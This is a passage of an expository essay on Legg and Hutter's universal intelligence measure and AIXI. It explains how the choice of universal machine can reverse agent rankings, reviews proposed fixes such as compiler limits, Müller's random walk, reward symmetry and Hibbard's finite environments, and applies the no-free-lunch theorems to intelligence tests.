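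*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to policies that choose at random. In that case μ rewards an action that A is more likely than B to take.

### Any two policies can be ranked either way

Combining this environment with Hibbard's Proposition 1 gives a stronger conclusion, which neither paper states. If two deterministic policies at some point act differently after the same history, while some reward is still at stake, then either policy can be made to rank above the other by choosing a suitable universal machine.

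To derive this, let g be the share of the total weight on rewards that falls at step k or later. In μ, A's value exceeds B's by exactly g. Applying Proposition 1 to μ with ε = g/2 gives

Υ(A) ≥ V(A, μ)/2 = V(B, μ)/2 + g/2 > Υ(B)

A machine built around an environment that rewards B's action at step k instead produces the opposite ranking. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a first disagreement at step 11, g is about 0.6, so any ε up to 0.3 is small enough. The argument also works for policies that choose at random, although the margin may be smaller. If A takes some action first with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, an environment that rewards that action separates them by 0.1.

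Theorem 18 shows that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Such an agent would rank higher on every universal machine. Two policies that never act differently after a history both can reach behave identically in every environment, so they always get the same score. If every universal machine is allowed, Υ therefore gives no ranking of distinct behaviours that holds on all of them.

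### Whether such machines are too contrived to matter

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose these machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, and they hope that the bad cases will help in the search for a natural one. Genewein and colleagues (2026) say that a prior favouring simple environments is "not an arbitrary choice" because it has a mathematical motivation. But a reason to favour simple environments doesn't determine which machine should define simplicity.

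*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) has a theorem closely related to Leike and Hutter's lemma, and concludes that any class of universal machines with desirable properties for induction must not allow arbitrary weights. This agrees with Hibbard's conclusion that universality alone is not enough, but neither work settles which class to use.

A machine may not have to be very contrived to reverse a ranking. The environment behind Corollary 14 is very simple, in that one first action is good forever and the others are bad forever. An unbiased machine would presumably give similar weights to the version that rewards A's first action and the version that rewards B's, so that they roughly cancel. But if the version favouring B takes 3 bits and the one favouring A takes 4, their weights are 1/8 and 1/16. This gives B a net gain of 0.0625, which is enough to overturn a lead of 0.05 for A across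 all other environments.

Real machines would need longer programs for both versions. At 20 and 21 bits, the net gain would be less than one millionth. So the reply shows that small differences between machines would not reverse the ranking of agents whose scores are far apart, but it does not establish that natural machines rank agents with close scores in the same order.

### Why prediction survives and control does not

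Another reply is that universal prediction, unlike the intelligence score, is reliable in the long run on any universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) relies on this when it counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every choice of universal machine. The machines may still disagree at the start. According to *Solomonoff induction*, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign to a given sequence "can be literally anything" if one is free to choose the machines.

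Moving from ξ to the dogmatic mixture ξ′ can take AIXI from the highest score to almost the lowest, even though it adds little to the bound on prediction loss. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a standard bound on a predictor's total expected loss over all time, −log w, where w is the initial weight of the true environment. The move to ξ′ reduces w by a factor of at most 2/ε. With ε = 0.01, this adds at most about 7.6 bits to the bound.

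A predictor learns from every mistake because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and a dogmatic AIXI never takes the action that would prove it wrong. The reply therefore holds for universal prediction and for AIXI's predictions about the course it actually follows, but not for AIXI's choices or its score.

### What training beforehand can repair

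Shane Legg and Joel Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, cite Hibbard's construction as the worst case. For typical learning programs and a fairly natural machine, they expect the choice of machine to matter, but perhaps not enough to rule out a useful test. Their more hopeful view of AIXI depends on training before the test.

Training would help in the environment of Corollary 14, where one bad first action is fatal, because an agent that could restart several times and was willing to try other actions would soon learn which one leads to reward. But an agent with a dogmatic prior may not try other actions. Leike and Hutter's theorem covers an agent's whole interaction with its environment, so if training counts as part of that interaction, a dogmatic prior can fix the agent's behaviour during training too.

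The training data would have to come from another agent's exploration. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent like AIXI can learn enough to act well if it is given the history of a policy that explores enough. This makes the reply plausible for agents trained on varied experience, although the training would improve only their later performance and not their score on the original Υ.

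### Agents that explore more

An agent can also do the exploring itself. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines two standards for eventual success in every environment of a class, neither of which involves a universal machine. Both use the gap between the best possible value and the agent's value from its present position. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this gap to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does. An agent that meets the weak standard may therefore keep making experiments that lose reward, as long as they become rare.

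AIXI fails even the weaker one. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no agent of its kind, with fixed initial beliefs, can meet it in the class of all computable environments. At some point the agent stops exploring because the expected gain is too small, and in some environments a better option becomes available after that.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent must explore early in its life, but a single unrewarded attempt at step 100 or later makes further attempts not worthwhile.

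Two modified agents do better, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes both:

- **BayesExp** switches to exploration whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and lowers the threshold over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the agent's planning horizon grows slowly enough.
- **Thompson sampling** draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. Its expected gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class.

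Exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, can overcome a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred is an environment other than ν. Eventually one of these draws leads the agent to depart from π. If no disaster follows, the agent has disproved ν, and the prior no longer holds it to π.

If the disaster is real, however, the agent cannot recover. Leike and Hutter observe that BayesExp must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent caught in a trap even counts as asymptotically optimal, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* credits Toby Ord with the dilemma that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* concludes that an asymptotically optimal agent will inevitably be destroyed or incapacitated.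 The danger is much smaller in environments that allow recovery from mistakes. With suitable discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss per step in these environments, relative to the best policy, shrinks to zero.

Exploration therefore lets an agent meet a standard of eventual success that doesn't depend on the universal machine, but the ranking given by Υ still depends on it. Asymptotic optimality ignores any finite number of early steps, while Υ weights early steps most heavily. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* compares the two aims in a choice among slot machines. One is known to pay slightly less than 1. One of the others pays 1, but the agent doesn't know which, and the rest pay nothing. With 100 candidates, 100 steps and a known payment of 0.99, always playing the known slot machine loses 1 unit of reward compared with perfect play, while Thompson sampling loses about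 50. The derivation for pairs of policies also applies to agents that explore, so under some universal machine Thompson sampling still ranks below an agent that does nothing.

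## Attempts to find an unbiased universal machine

All these reversals depend on being free to use any universal machine, so the obvious fix is a rule that allows only some of them. Making the definition of "universal" stricter is not enough. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* distinguishes three definitions. The weakest requires only that some program produce each output. A stronger one requires the machine to give each output at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other machine gives it. The strictest requires the machine to imitate any other machine after reading a suitable prefix. The machine that Hibbard built around a single environment meets even the strictest definition, because a prefix of ten zeros turns it into an ordinary universal machine.

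### Limiting the machine's size

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the universal machine's number of states and tape symbols. A Turing machine is a table that gives, for each pair of state and symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With 5 states and 5 symbols, the table has 25 entries, each with 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 possibilities if we ignore halting. That makes about 3 × 10^42 possible tables, so the choice of table carries at most about 141 bits of information.

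This is enough to exclude a machine with a complicated environment built in. Suppose chess takes 1,000 bits on some ordinary machine, which needs 300 bits to interpret such tables. If a 5-by-5 machine had a one-bit program for chess, the ordinary machine could produce chess from the interpreter, the table and that one bit. That would take about 442 bits, contradicting the assumption that chess takes 1,000.

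But a 141-bit limit is loose, because each extra bit of description length halves an environment's weight. An environment where the first action decides everything can be built into the machine with only a few bits, so a size limit does little to prevent reversals that rely on such an environment. A size limit also doesn't identify a single machine. Swapping the symbols 0 and 1 throughout a two-symbol machine's table gives another machine of the same size, and which of two environments is simpler may differ between the two machines.

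*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) critiques François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Chollet's formula for how hard a task is to generalise to also uses program lengths, and changing the language can alter the result by far more than an additive constant. The paper similarly recommends using one fixed language, chosen to minimise the information built into it. That aim is sensible, but measuring how much information is built into a language requires another language.

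### Requiring short compilers

A different rule compares the candidate with a reference machine U that everyone accepts. In his 2005 book, Hutter proposed that U should need only a short compiler to run the candidate. Leike and Hutter considered adding the reverse, that the candidate should need only a short compiler to run U. They calculated upper bounds on the lengths of both compilers for their own bad machines.

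One of these machines produces the dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow a chosen policy π. The other produces what Leike and Hutter call the indifference prior, for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Each program begins with m extra bits, and when there are two possible actions, the machine flips the agent's k-th action if the k-th bit is 1. The score sums over all programs, half of which flip any given action. The environment therefore in effect receives coin tosses whatever the agent does, and every policy gets the same score.

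The table gives their bounds and the same calculation for Hibbard's machine, which is built around an environment μ and leads to the ordinary machine after n + 1 zeros.

| Bad machine | Extra bits for U to run it | Extra bits for it to run U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
| Dogmatic, policy π, threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
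| Built around μ | K(U) + K(μ) + K(n) + constant | n + 1 |

Hutter's original condition is too weak to exclude the indifference machine. A lifetime m of a million steps is easy to describe, so K(m) is small and U can run the machine with a short program. The reverse condition does exclude it, because the indifference machine needs a million bits to run U.

The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. If π is "do nothing" and ε is 0.01, K(π) and K(ε) are small and the reverse compiler needs only 7 bits. A limit of 4 bits still admits ε = 0.1, and a limit of 1 bit admits ε = 0.5, which keeps AIXI following π whenever the value of π is more than half the maximum. A very strict limit on the other compiler might exclude all of these machines, but that limit would have to be close to the compiler's fixed overhead, K(U) plus a constant, which varies with U. The machine built around μ fails if μ is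 chess and may pass if μ is simple, much as under the size limit.

The larger difficulty is that the rule only moves the choice to the reference machine U, as Leike and Hutter observe. If U is the chess machine, the chess machine passes and ordinary machines fail. Requiring short compilers in both directions makes this worse in one respect, because the test is then symmetric and can show that two machines are very different, but not which one is unusual.

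### Letting the machines vote

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a reference machine by using the asymmetry between the two compilers. For example, assigning a one-bit program to one string of a million coin tosses turns a natural machine, U_nice, into an unnatural one, U_bad. U_bad can imitate U_nice with one extra bit, while U_nice needs about a million extra bits to imitate U_bad. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, then machines that many others imitate easily should be the natural ones.

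Müller defined a random walk over all universal computers. After a computer reads one bit, its behavior on the rest of its input defines a new computer, and the walk moves to that computer. If both possible bits lead to universal computers, a coin toss decides between them, and if only one does, the walk takes that one. Müller hoped the walk would settle into a stationary distribution, in which each computer has a fixed long-run share of the visits. Averaging over all computers, weighted by these shares, would then give each string a probability that does not depend on any particular machine.

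No such distribution exists. The proof constructs a sequence of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃, …, which Müller compares to a computer virus. M₁ reads one bit, M₂ reads the next two, and M₃ reads the next three. If the bits that Mᵢ reads are all zeros, it starts to behave like an ordinary universal computer. Otherwise it becomes Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of continuing is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂ and 7/8 at M₃, and it approaches 1 so quickly that the product of all these chances is about 0.29. A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least about a 29 per cent chance of never returning there. Because every computer in the walk can reach every other, this drives the long-run share of each computer to zero.

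A second proof shows more clearly why. Applying any reversible, computable renaming of strings to the outputs of every computer does not change how the computers imitate one another, so a string and its renamed version must have the same probability. Every string can be renamed into infinitely many others. Infinitely many strings cannot share one positive probability, just as Legg and Hutter's environments could not share one positive weight, so each string must have probability zero.

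The walk does settle down for some restricted sets of computers. In Müller's example, all the computers reset to one chosen universal computer whenever a certain word appears in the input. With a ten-bit word, that computer has a share of at least 1/1,024. But the result depends on which word and which computer are chosen, and renaming the outputs of any set that works gives another that works equally well.

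Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because each will face the ambiguity of renaming. His theorems cover only this walk and others with the same symmetry, so the general claim rests on analogy. The argument also applies to intelligence measures. Legg and Hutter define an environment's complexity by its number in a list, so someone could lower the complexity of chess by moving it to the top of the list, without changing the machine. Excluding contrived lists by allowing only simple renamings would not remove the dependence, because deciding which renamings are simple requires a machine.

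### Symmetry between reward and punishment

A measure can be made to ignore a few chosen renamings. Samuel Alexander and Hutter did this for the sign of the reward in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, which they offer as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question about what else a universal machine should satisfy. They let rewards run from −1 to 1 and admit only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. Every agent π then has a dual, which acts as π would if the sign of every reward were reversed. Every environment also has a dual, in which all rewards have the opposite sign. The dual agent's expected total reward in the dual environment is the negative of π's in the original.

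The condition is that every environment has the same complexity as its dual. The dual of an agent π then scores −Υ(π). An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. For example, an agent that always repeats one action may earn 0.3 by luck in some environment, but it loses 0.3 in the dual, and the two cancel because both environments have the same weight.

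Alexander and Hutter prove that some universal machines assign the same complexity to every environment and its dual, which is the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. They construct one by modifying an arbitrary universal machine so that every program begins with one of two one-bit keywords, POS or NEG. The rest of the program runs as before if the keyword is POS, but NEG reverses the sign of every reward, both in the history the program reads and in the rewards it issues. If an environment took 20 bits on the old machine and its dual took 24, both now take 21, because the 20-bit program can produce either one depending on the keyword.

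Because this works on any machine (given a suitable way of encoding histories), the condition does little to narrow the choice of machine. Adding the keywords to the machine built around chess gives chess and reversed chess weight 1/4 each, and everything else together can move a score by less than 0.001. A learner that quickly worked out from its rewards whether to win or lose could score close to 0.5. Deep Blue, whose moves don't depend on a reward signal, would score 0. The condition removes the advantage of a hard-wired chess player, which is an improvement, but the test is still about chess. A symmetric machine built around Go could reverse the ranking of two learners if one is better at chess and the other at Go.

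The symmetry requirement also permits a measure that barely distinguishes between agents. An environment that always gives a reward of 0 is its own dual, so a symmetric machine can give it enough weight that every agent scores within 0.001 of 0.

It is not entirely clear what a negative score should mean. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test must know the answers, so one could argue for dropping the minus sign. Alexander and Hutter accept both versions as valid, with the signed score measuring performance and the absolute value measuring the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction.

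They leave as an exercise the corresponding condition on actions, which is that relabelling the actions in an environment should not change its complexity. This condition removes the simplest of Leike and Hutter's reversals, at least with two actions. An environment where "left" leads to full reward forever and "right" to none has the same weight as its copy with the labels swapped, so every agent earns the same total reward across the two.

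The symmetry condition could also cover relabellings that change from step to step, such as swapping "left" and "right" at step 3 but not at step 4. The weights would then have to stay the same under every pattern of swaps. The indifference machine has this property, and all policies score the same on it. Symmetry can therefore remove particular biases, but a strong enough symmetry condition also removes the differences between agents that the measure was meant to detect.

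### Choosing a machine that suits our world

Hibbard wanted a machine that favours environments like ours, whereas the proposals so far all look for one that favours nothing in particular. He had found that weighting certain finite environments equally gives every agent the same score, and concluded that a useful measure needs environments whose past helps an agent predict their future.

He proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, without recursion and with memory fixed in advance, so that each is a finite state machine. Programs have a minimum and a maximum length, and they may use a source of true random numbers. Actions and observations are numbers, as rewards already are, and the language includes arithmetic.

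Numbers allow an agent to use similarity. If an action of 3.0 has earned a reward of 0.8 and an action of 3.2 has earned 0.9, then in an environment built from arithmetic and a few conditions, 3.1 will probably earn something in between. If the actions were arbitrary labels, the agent could infer nothing about a third action from the results of two others. Hibbard argues that people predict the physical world in this way, since its states never repeat exactly, and that numerical operations skew the distribution towards the physical world.

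Using an ordinary programming language with a minimum program length excludes a machine built around one environment, because nobody designed the language for that purpose and the minimum length rules out one-character programs. Whoever runs the test also has less opportunity to tune the language to a particular agent. But the language, the two length limits and the list of arithmetic operations still have to be chosen, and a built-in sine function would shorten the programs for oscillating environments. Hibbard called his model a good candidate basis for a measure but calculated no scores with it. Legg and Veness later used BF, a deliberately minimal language, for their practical test.

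This change of aim brings back a kind of bias that Legg and Hutter had turned to computation to avoid. An ordinary numerical language reflects the physical world as human scientists and programmers have found it convenient to describe, so it is biased towards humans as well as towards physics. That bias may be acceptable, or even desirable, to someone who wants to know how well a system will do in our world, but the resulting score does not place the system on a scale for all possible agents.

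### Using the world itself

In a more literal version, the environment itself would run the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are part of the environment they act in. Each agent is a finite pattern in an environment that can carry out any computation and in which every small region changes according to the same local rule. The paper's example is the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours.

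Since the environment is itself a universal computer, Lewandowski and colleagues take it as the reference machine. They use it to define interactivity, a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour much easier to describe. This measure is different from Υ and is not used to weight test environments. If Υ used the same machine, it would give a large weight to whatever our world can produce from a short program. Nobody could build chess into the machine to increase its weight unless the laws of physics already included it.

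Some choice would remain even then. The pattern of cells must be converted into a string of bits, and the length of the resulting program can depend on whether the cells are listed row by row or in a spiral. This is Müller's renaming problem again. It is also unclear whether our world is a universal computer. Hibbard cites Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe holds at most 10^90 bits, which would make it a finite state machine.

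Program lengths on the world are also uncomputable in general, so in their experiments Lewandowski and colleagues replace the world with the agent itself. They measure complexity by the error of the agent's own predictions, and interactivity by how much continued learning reduces that error. A deep linear network sustained its interactivity over time, while a nonlinear network's interactivity collapsed. This result helps show which networks keep adapting, but each network produced the behaviour that its own predictor had to predict. With each agent as its own reference machine, different agents are no longer measured on a common scale, which the reference machine was meant to provide.

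### Settling the matter by agreement

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a recent extension of AIXI, follows Occam's razor in giving simpler universes a higher initial probability, but Occam's razor does not determine which universal machine to use. The textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents the theory behind AIXI as a formal account of what it means to act intelligently in an unknown environment. The book's abstract on Google DeepMind's 2024 page calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Leike and Hutter had earlier allowed that AIXI might still be a gold standard, but only as a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

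*Realism about the external world* keeps only the results for predictions that hold on every machine. That is not an alternative here, because it would leave Υ without any rankings.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats the choice of machine more explicitly. It proposes that everyone agree on a minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option that people would expect one another to pick. Personal preferences go into an oracle, a string of extra information that the machine can consult, which may include interpreters for anyone's favourite languages. Mathematically this changes little, because a machine with a finite oracle is equivalent to another universal machine with that information built in. The advantage is that the oracle's influence appears as a separate term in the bounds on prediction error, and the remaining constants are small enough that the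 choice of minimal machine matters little.

A few bits can still change which of two agents gets the higher intelligence score, but describing each test's machine as an agreed machine plus an oracle would make a biased test easier to recognise. The chess machine would be described as the agreed machine plus an oracle containing a description of chess, so anyone reading the score could see from the oracle what the test favoured.

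## The no-free-lunch theorem and a test on which every agent scores the same

The remedies so far mostly keep program length as the measure of simplicity and try to control the universal machine used to measure it. One could instead drop program length and weight every environment equally. Legg and Hutter could not do that because their class of environments is infinite, but in a finite class equal weights have a finite sum, and nobody has to choose a universal machine. Hibbard showed in 2008 that, with one extra condition on the environments, every agent then gets exactly the same score, whether it is AIXI or a program that does nothing. His proof adapts the no-free-lunch theorem for search algorithms.

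### The theorem about search

Search here means looking for a good candidate without knowing in advance how good each one is. An unknown function f gives each candidate in a finite set X a value from a finite set Y. For example, X could contain a thousand cake recipes, and Y the marks from 1 to 10 that a taster can award. A search algorithm picks a candidate, learns its value, and uses everything it has learned so far to pick the next one, never picking the same candidate twice.

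Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two such algorithms a and b, any number of queries m and any sequence d of m values,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over all functions f from X to Y. If every function is equally likely, each sequence of values is therefore exactly as likely under one algorithm as under the other. Any measure of performance that depends only on the sequence, such as the best value found so far, has the same average for both. The result also covers algorithms that choose at random. Someone looking for a maximum gains nothing, on this average, by climbing towards higher values instead of descending towards lower ones.

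With three candidates and the values 0 and 1, there are eight functions, few enough to check by hand. Algorithm a always queries candidates 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Algorithm b also starts with candidate 1, but goes to candidate 3 next if the first value was 1, and to candidate 2 if it was 0. The function with values 1, 0, 1 gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 under a and 1, 1, 0 under b, and the function with values 1, 1, 0 gives 1, 1, 0 under a and 1, 0, 1 under b. Over all eight functions, each algorithm produces each of the eight possible sequences exactly once. Both find a 1 within two queries on six of the eight functions.

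The general proof considers one query at a time. Among the functions that agree with the values an algorithm has already seen, every possible value of an untried candidate is equally common. How the algorithm chooses its next candidate therefore can't change the odds of finding a particular value. Wolpert and Macready sum up the intuition by noting that, over all functions together, past performance has no bearing on future performance.

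Two algorithms with the same average performance can still differ in how much they beat each other by. Wolpert and Macready construct two algorithms and a performance measure for which one algorithm beats the other by 2 points on some function, while the other never wins by 2 points on any function and makes up the difference through smaller wins. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms and proving results about non-uniform distributions. He and Macready did not present it as a description of real problems.

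The ban on repeated queries matters more for what follows. Many practical search algorithms retry candidates because they keep no record of the ones they have tried. Wolpert and Macready treat these repeats as a distortion and count only distinct queries. The amount of repetition depends in a complicated way on both the algorithm and the problem, so they saw no simple correction.

### How even the weights must be

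The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions from X to Y. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any member's values among the candidates always produces another member of the set. When all functions in a set are equally likely, all non-repeating algorithms perform equally on every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint (2004) state this sharper result in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* and credit it to Schumacher's 2000 dissertation and a 2001 paper by Schumacher, Vose and Whitley.

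Four functions assign a 1 to exactly one of four candidates and a 0 to the others. These functions form a closed set, because moving the 1 to another candidate gives another of the four. Adding the function that has 1s at the first two candidates makes the set no longer closed, since it lacks the functions with two 1s in other places, and the order of search begins to matter. An algorithm that starts with the first candidate finds a 1 immediately on two of the five functions, while one that starts with the last candidate does so on only one.

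Igel and Toussaint (2001) proved in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that closed sets are a negligible share of all possible sets. With four candidates and two values, their formula gives 31 closed sets out of 65,535, or about one in 2,100. With eight candidates it gives 511 out of roughly 10^77.

Counting sets this way is weak evidence about practice, because nobody chooses a set of problems at random. Igel and Toussaint recognise this and add an argument from structure. Suppose only some candidates are neighbours, and no function in the set gives its highest and lowest values to two neighbours. For example, recipes that differ by a pinch of salt would be neighbours, and no taster would score one 1 and the other 10. If the functions are not constant, the set cannot be closed, because some shuffle would bring the two extremes together.

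Igel and Toussaint also show that when functions have unequal weights, all algorithms perform equally if and only if any two functions that contain the same values the same number of times have the same weight. A function with three 1s may count for more than a function with two, but the weight must not depend on which candidates have the 1s. If this condition fails, at least two algorithms differ on some performance measure, though the difference may be very small. Igel and Toussaint call this the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". The condition is easy to overlook, and Sroka (2026) starts from it in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* to ask when the uniform average stops reflecting benchmark results.

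### Hibbard's finite environments

To get a measure of intelligence with even weights, Hibbard replaced Turing machines with finite state machines. A finite state machine is a device with a fixed number of internal states, and in his model it amounts to a lookup table:

f : S × A → S × O × R

For each state in S and each action in A, the table lists the next state, an observation from O and a reward from R. All four sets are finite. The machine starts in state 1. The agent sees the observations and rewards but not the state.

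The number of possible machines grows quickly with the number of states, n. If any table entry is allowed, there are (n × |O| × |R|)^(n × |A|) machines, where |O|, |R| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, rewards and actions. With ten states, two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are already about 10^32 machines.

Hibbard admits machines with between L and H states. Each size n has a total weight Wₙ, these weights add up to 1, and all the machines of one size share its weight equally. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its values in all the machines:

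V(π) = Σ (Wₙ / |F(n)|) × Σ V(π, f)

The outer sum runs over the sizes from L to H, and the inner sum runs over the set F(n) of machines with n states. The value V(π, f) is the expected weighted total of the agent's rewards over M(n) steps, where the step weights add up to 1.

The lower limit L is meant to stop a few tiny environments from deciding the result, as one environment does in Proposition 1. With two actions, one observation and two rewards, there are only four one-state machines, so if size 1 had half the total weight, each would have an eighth. The upper limit H makes the class finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink towards zero. Wₙ can stay level or even rise with n, so that complex environments count for more than simple ones.

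The number of steps and the weights on them can both vary with the size of the environment. Hibbard wanted this because larger environments take longer to learn. If the first hundred steps always carried most of the weight, even the best agents would get almost no credit for learning in an environment that takes a million steps to understand.

Hibbard also had physical reasons for using a finite model. He found Pei Wang's argument convincing that limited resources are an essential part of what intelligence means. He also relied on Seth Lloyd's limit on the information in the universe, which allows it no more than 2^(10^90) states, and on Lloyd's estimate that it has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations. He argues that a finite model need not be trivial, because the universe is finite and not trivial. These are good reasons to allow a finite measure, but they do not determine L,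 H or the weights, and they do not support treating all machines of one size equally.

The model also weights behaviours unevenly. Swapping the labels of states 2 and 3 throughout a table usually gives a different table with the same behaviour. Hibbard counts both tables, and accepts that this implicitly weights each behaviour by the number of tables that produce it.

### Why no state may repeat

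An agent in one of these machines can return to an earlier state and take the same action again, which the search theorem does not allow. Repeating a query in a search is wasteful because it reveals nothing new, but an agent collects reward at every step, so repeating a good action earns reward again.

Hibbard therefore adds the no-repeating-state condition, which bars an environment from returning to an earlier state. Such a machine must eventually stop, so it needs at least one final state, and every route from the start to a final state must last at least M(n) steps. A machine with n states can visit each of them only once, so M(n) cannot be larger than n.

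The condition excludes most machines unless runs are very short. Suppose a machine has 365 states and each entry in its table leads to a state chosen at random. By the same calculation as in the birthday problem, an agent has returned to an earlier state by step 23 in just over half of such machines.

### Proposition 2 and its proof

Hibbard's Proposition 2 holds for the machines that satisfy the condition, with equal weights for machines of the same size. For every agent π,

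V(π) = (sum of the rewards in R) / |R|

Every agent scores the plain average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 0.5. If they are 0, 0.1 and 1, they all score about 0.37.

The proof compares machines that differ in a single reward. It fixes a number of states n, a step i, a state s and an action a.

1. Take any machine that gives reward r₁ for action a in state s, and change that one entry to r₂. This pairs each machine that gives r₁ there with exactly one machine that gives r₂. The change leaves every transition between states alone, so both partners satisfy the no-repeating-state condition.
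2. The agent's interaction with the two partners is identical until it takes action a in state s. It cannot have been in s before, so it has never met the entry where they differ. The probability that it is in s at step i and takes action a is therefore the same for both.
3. Added up over all machines of this size, every reward in R is therefore equally likely to be the one that the agent collects from this entry at step i.
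4. At step i the agent is always in some state and takes some action. Adding up over all states and actions, each reward has probability 1/|R|, so the expected reward at step i is the plain average.

This holds at every step and for every size. Because the weights on steps and the weights on sizes each add up to 1, the overall score is the same average whatever weights Hibbard chooses.

Without the condition, the second step of the proof fails because an agent that had been in s before could have received r₁ from one partner and r₂ from the other. If it learns from rewards, it may then choose differently when it returns to s.

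Proposition 2 also follows from Wolpert and Macready's theorem. If the transitions and observations are fixed, each state-action pair can be treated as a candidate whose value is its reward, and a run that never repeats a state is then a search that never repeats a candidate. The agent can choose only among the actions available in its present state, but the theorem covers algorithms with such limits. This derivation gives a stronger conclusion than Hibbard's. All agents have the same probability of receiving each complete sequence of rewards, so replacing the weighted total with another function of the rewards, such as the longest run of successes, would not separate them either.

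It also follows that only the rewards have to vary evenly. An agent given a full map of the states and observations in advance would still score the average, as long as every possible assignment of rewards to the map had equal weight. Proposition 2 applies to this finite measure but not directly to Υ, whose weights are far from even.

### A test with two steps

The smallest useful example has two actions (left and right), two possible rewards (0 and 1), and two steps. The machine shows the same blank observation at every step.

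Suppose first that the machine is in one state at step 1 and a different state at step 2, whatever the agent does. Each state has a reward of 0 or 1 for left and another for right, so there are four entries and 2^4 = 16 reward tables. At step 1, either action earns a reward of 1 in half of the tables. The same is true at step 2, because among the tables with any given rewards in the first state, each action in the second state earns 1 in half. Every policy therefore averages 0.5 per step, including one that uses the first result to choose its second action.

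Now suppose the machine stays in a single state, so both steps use the same two rewards. There are then only four possible reward tables. The table below shows the rewards at the two steps for three policies that all start with left.

| Rewards for left and right | Keep after a 1, switch after a 0 | Always left | Switch after a 1, keep after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
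| 1 and 0 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| Average per step | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The policy that repeats a rewarded action and drops an unrewarded one now scores highest, and the policy that does the opposite scores lowest. All four tables have the same weight, so equal weighting alone does not make every agent score the same. The four tables are Hibbard's finite model with L = H = 1 and two steps, without his condition.

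The gap widens in longer runs. Over ten steps in the same state, the sensible policy averages 0.725 and the reverse policy 0.275. The gap narrows if the machine has more states and the run stays short. In machines with n states and no restriction on transitions, the agent is back in its starting state at step 2 in one machine out of n, so the sensible policy averages 0.5 + 0.125/n over two steps, or 0.5125 with ten states. A tester who used large machines and short runs could therefore find that agents score almost the same without imposing Hibbard's condition.

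The one-state example is a two-armed bandit, the standard name for a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Wolpert and Macready's general framework from 2005 covers bandits as well as the original search problems.

Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, explain why the theorem fails when a search revisits candidates. They treat a second visit to a candidate as a visit to a new copy that must have the same value. This turns a search with repeats into a search without them, but over a set of functions that is no longer closed under permutation. In the two-step example, the four tables become the four, out of sixteen possible, in which the second state has the same rewards as the first. One of these has rewards 1 and 0 in both states. Shuffling its entries can give 1 and 1 in the first state and 0 and 0 in the second, which is not one of the four.

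For search, Marshall and Hinton reach a practical conclusion opposite to that of the bandit example. They consider performance measures that depend only on the distinct values found and never fall when more are found. On these measures, a randomly chosen algorithm that never repeats can be expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen one that does, for any distribution of problems. Repetition helps the agent in the two-step test because Hibbard's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, adds up all rewards, including repeated ones.

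### The second law as a defence

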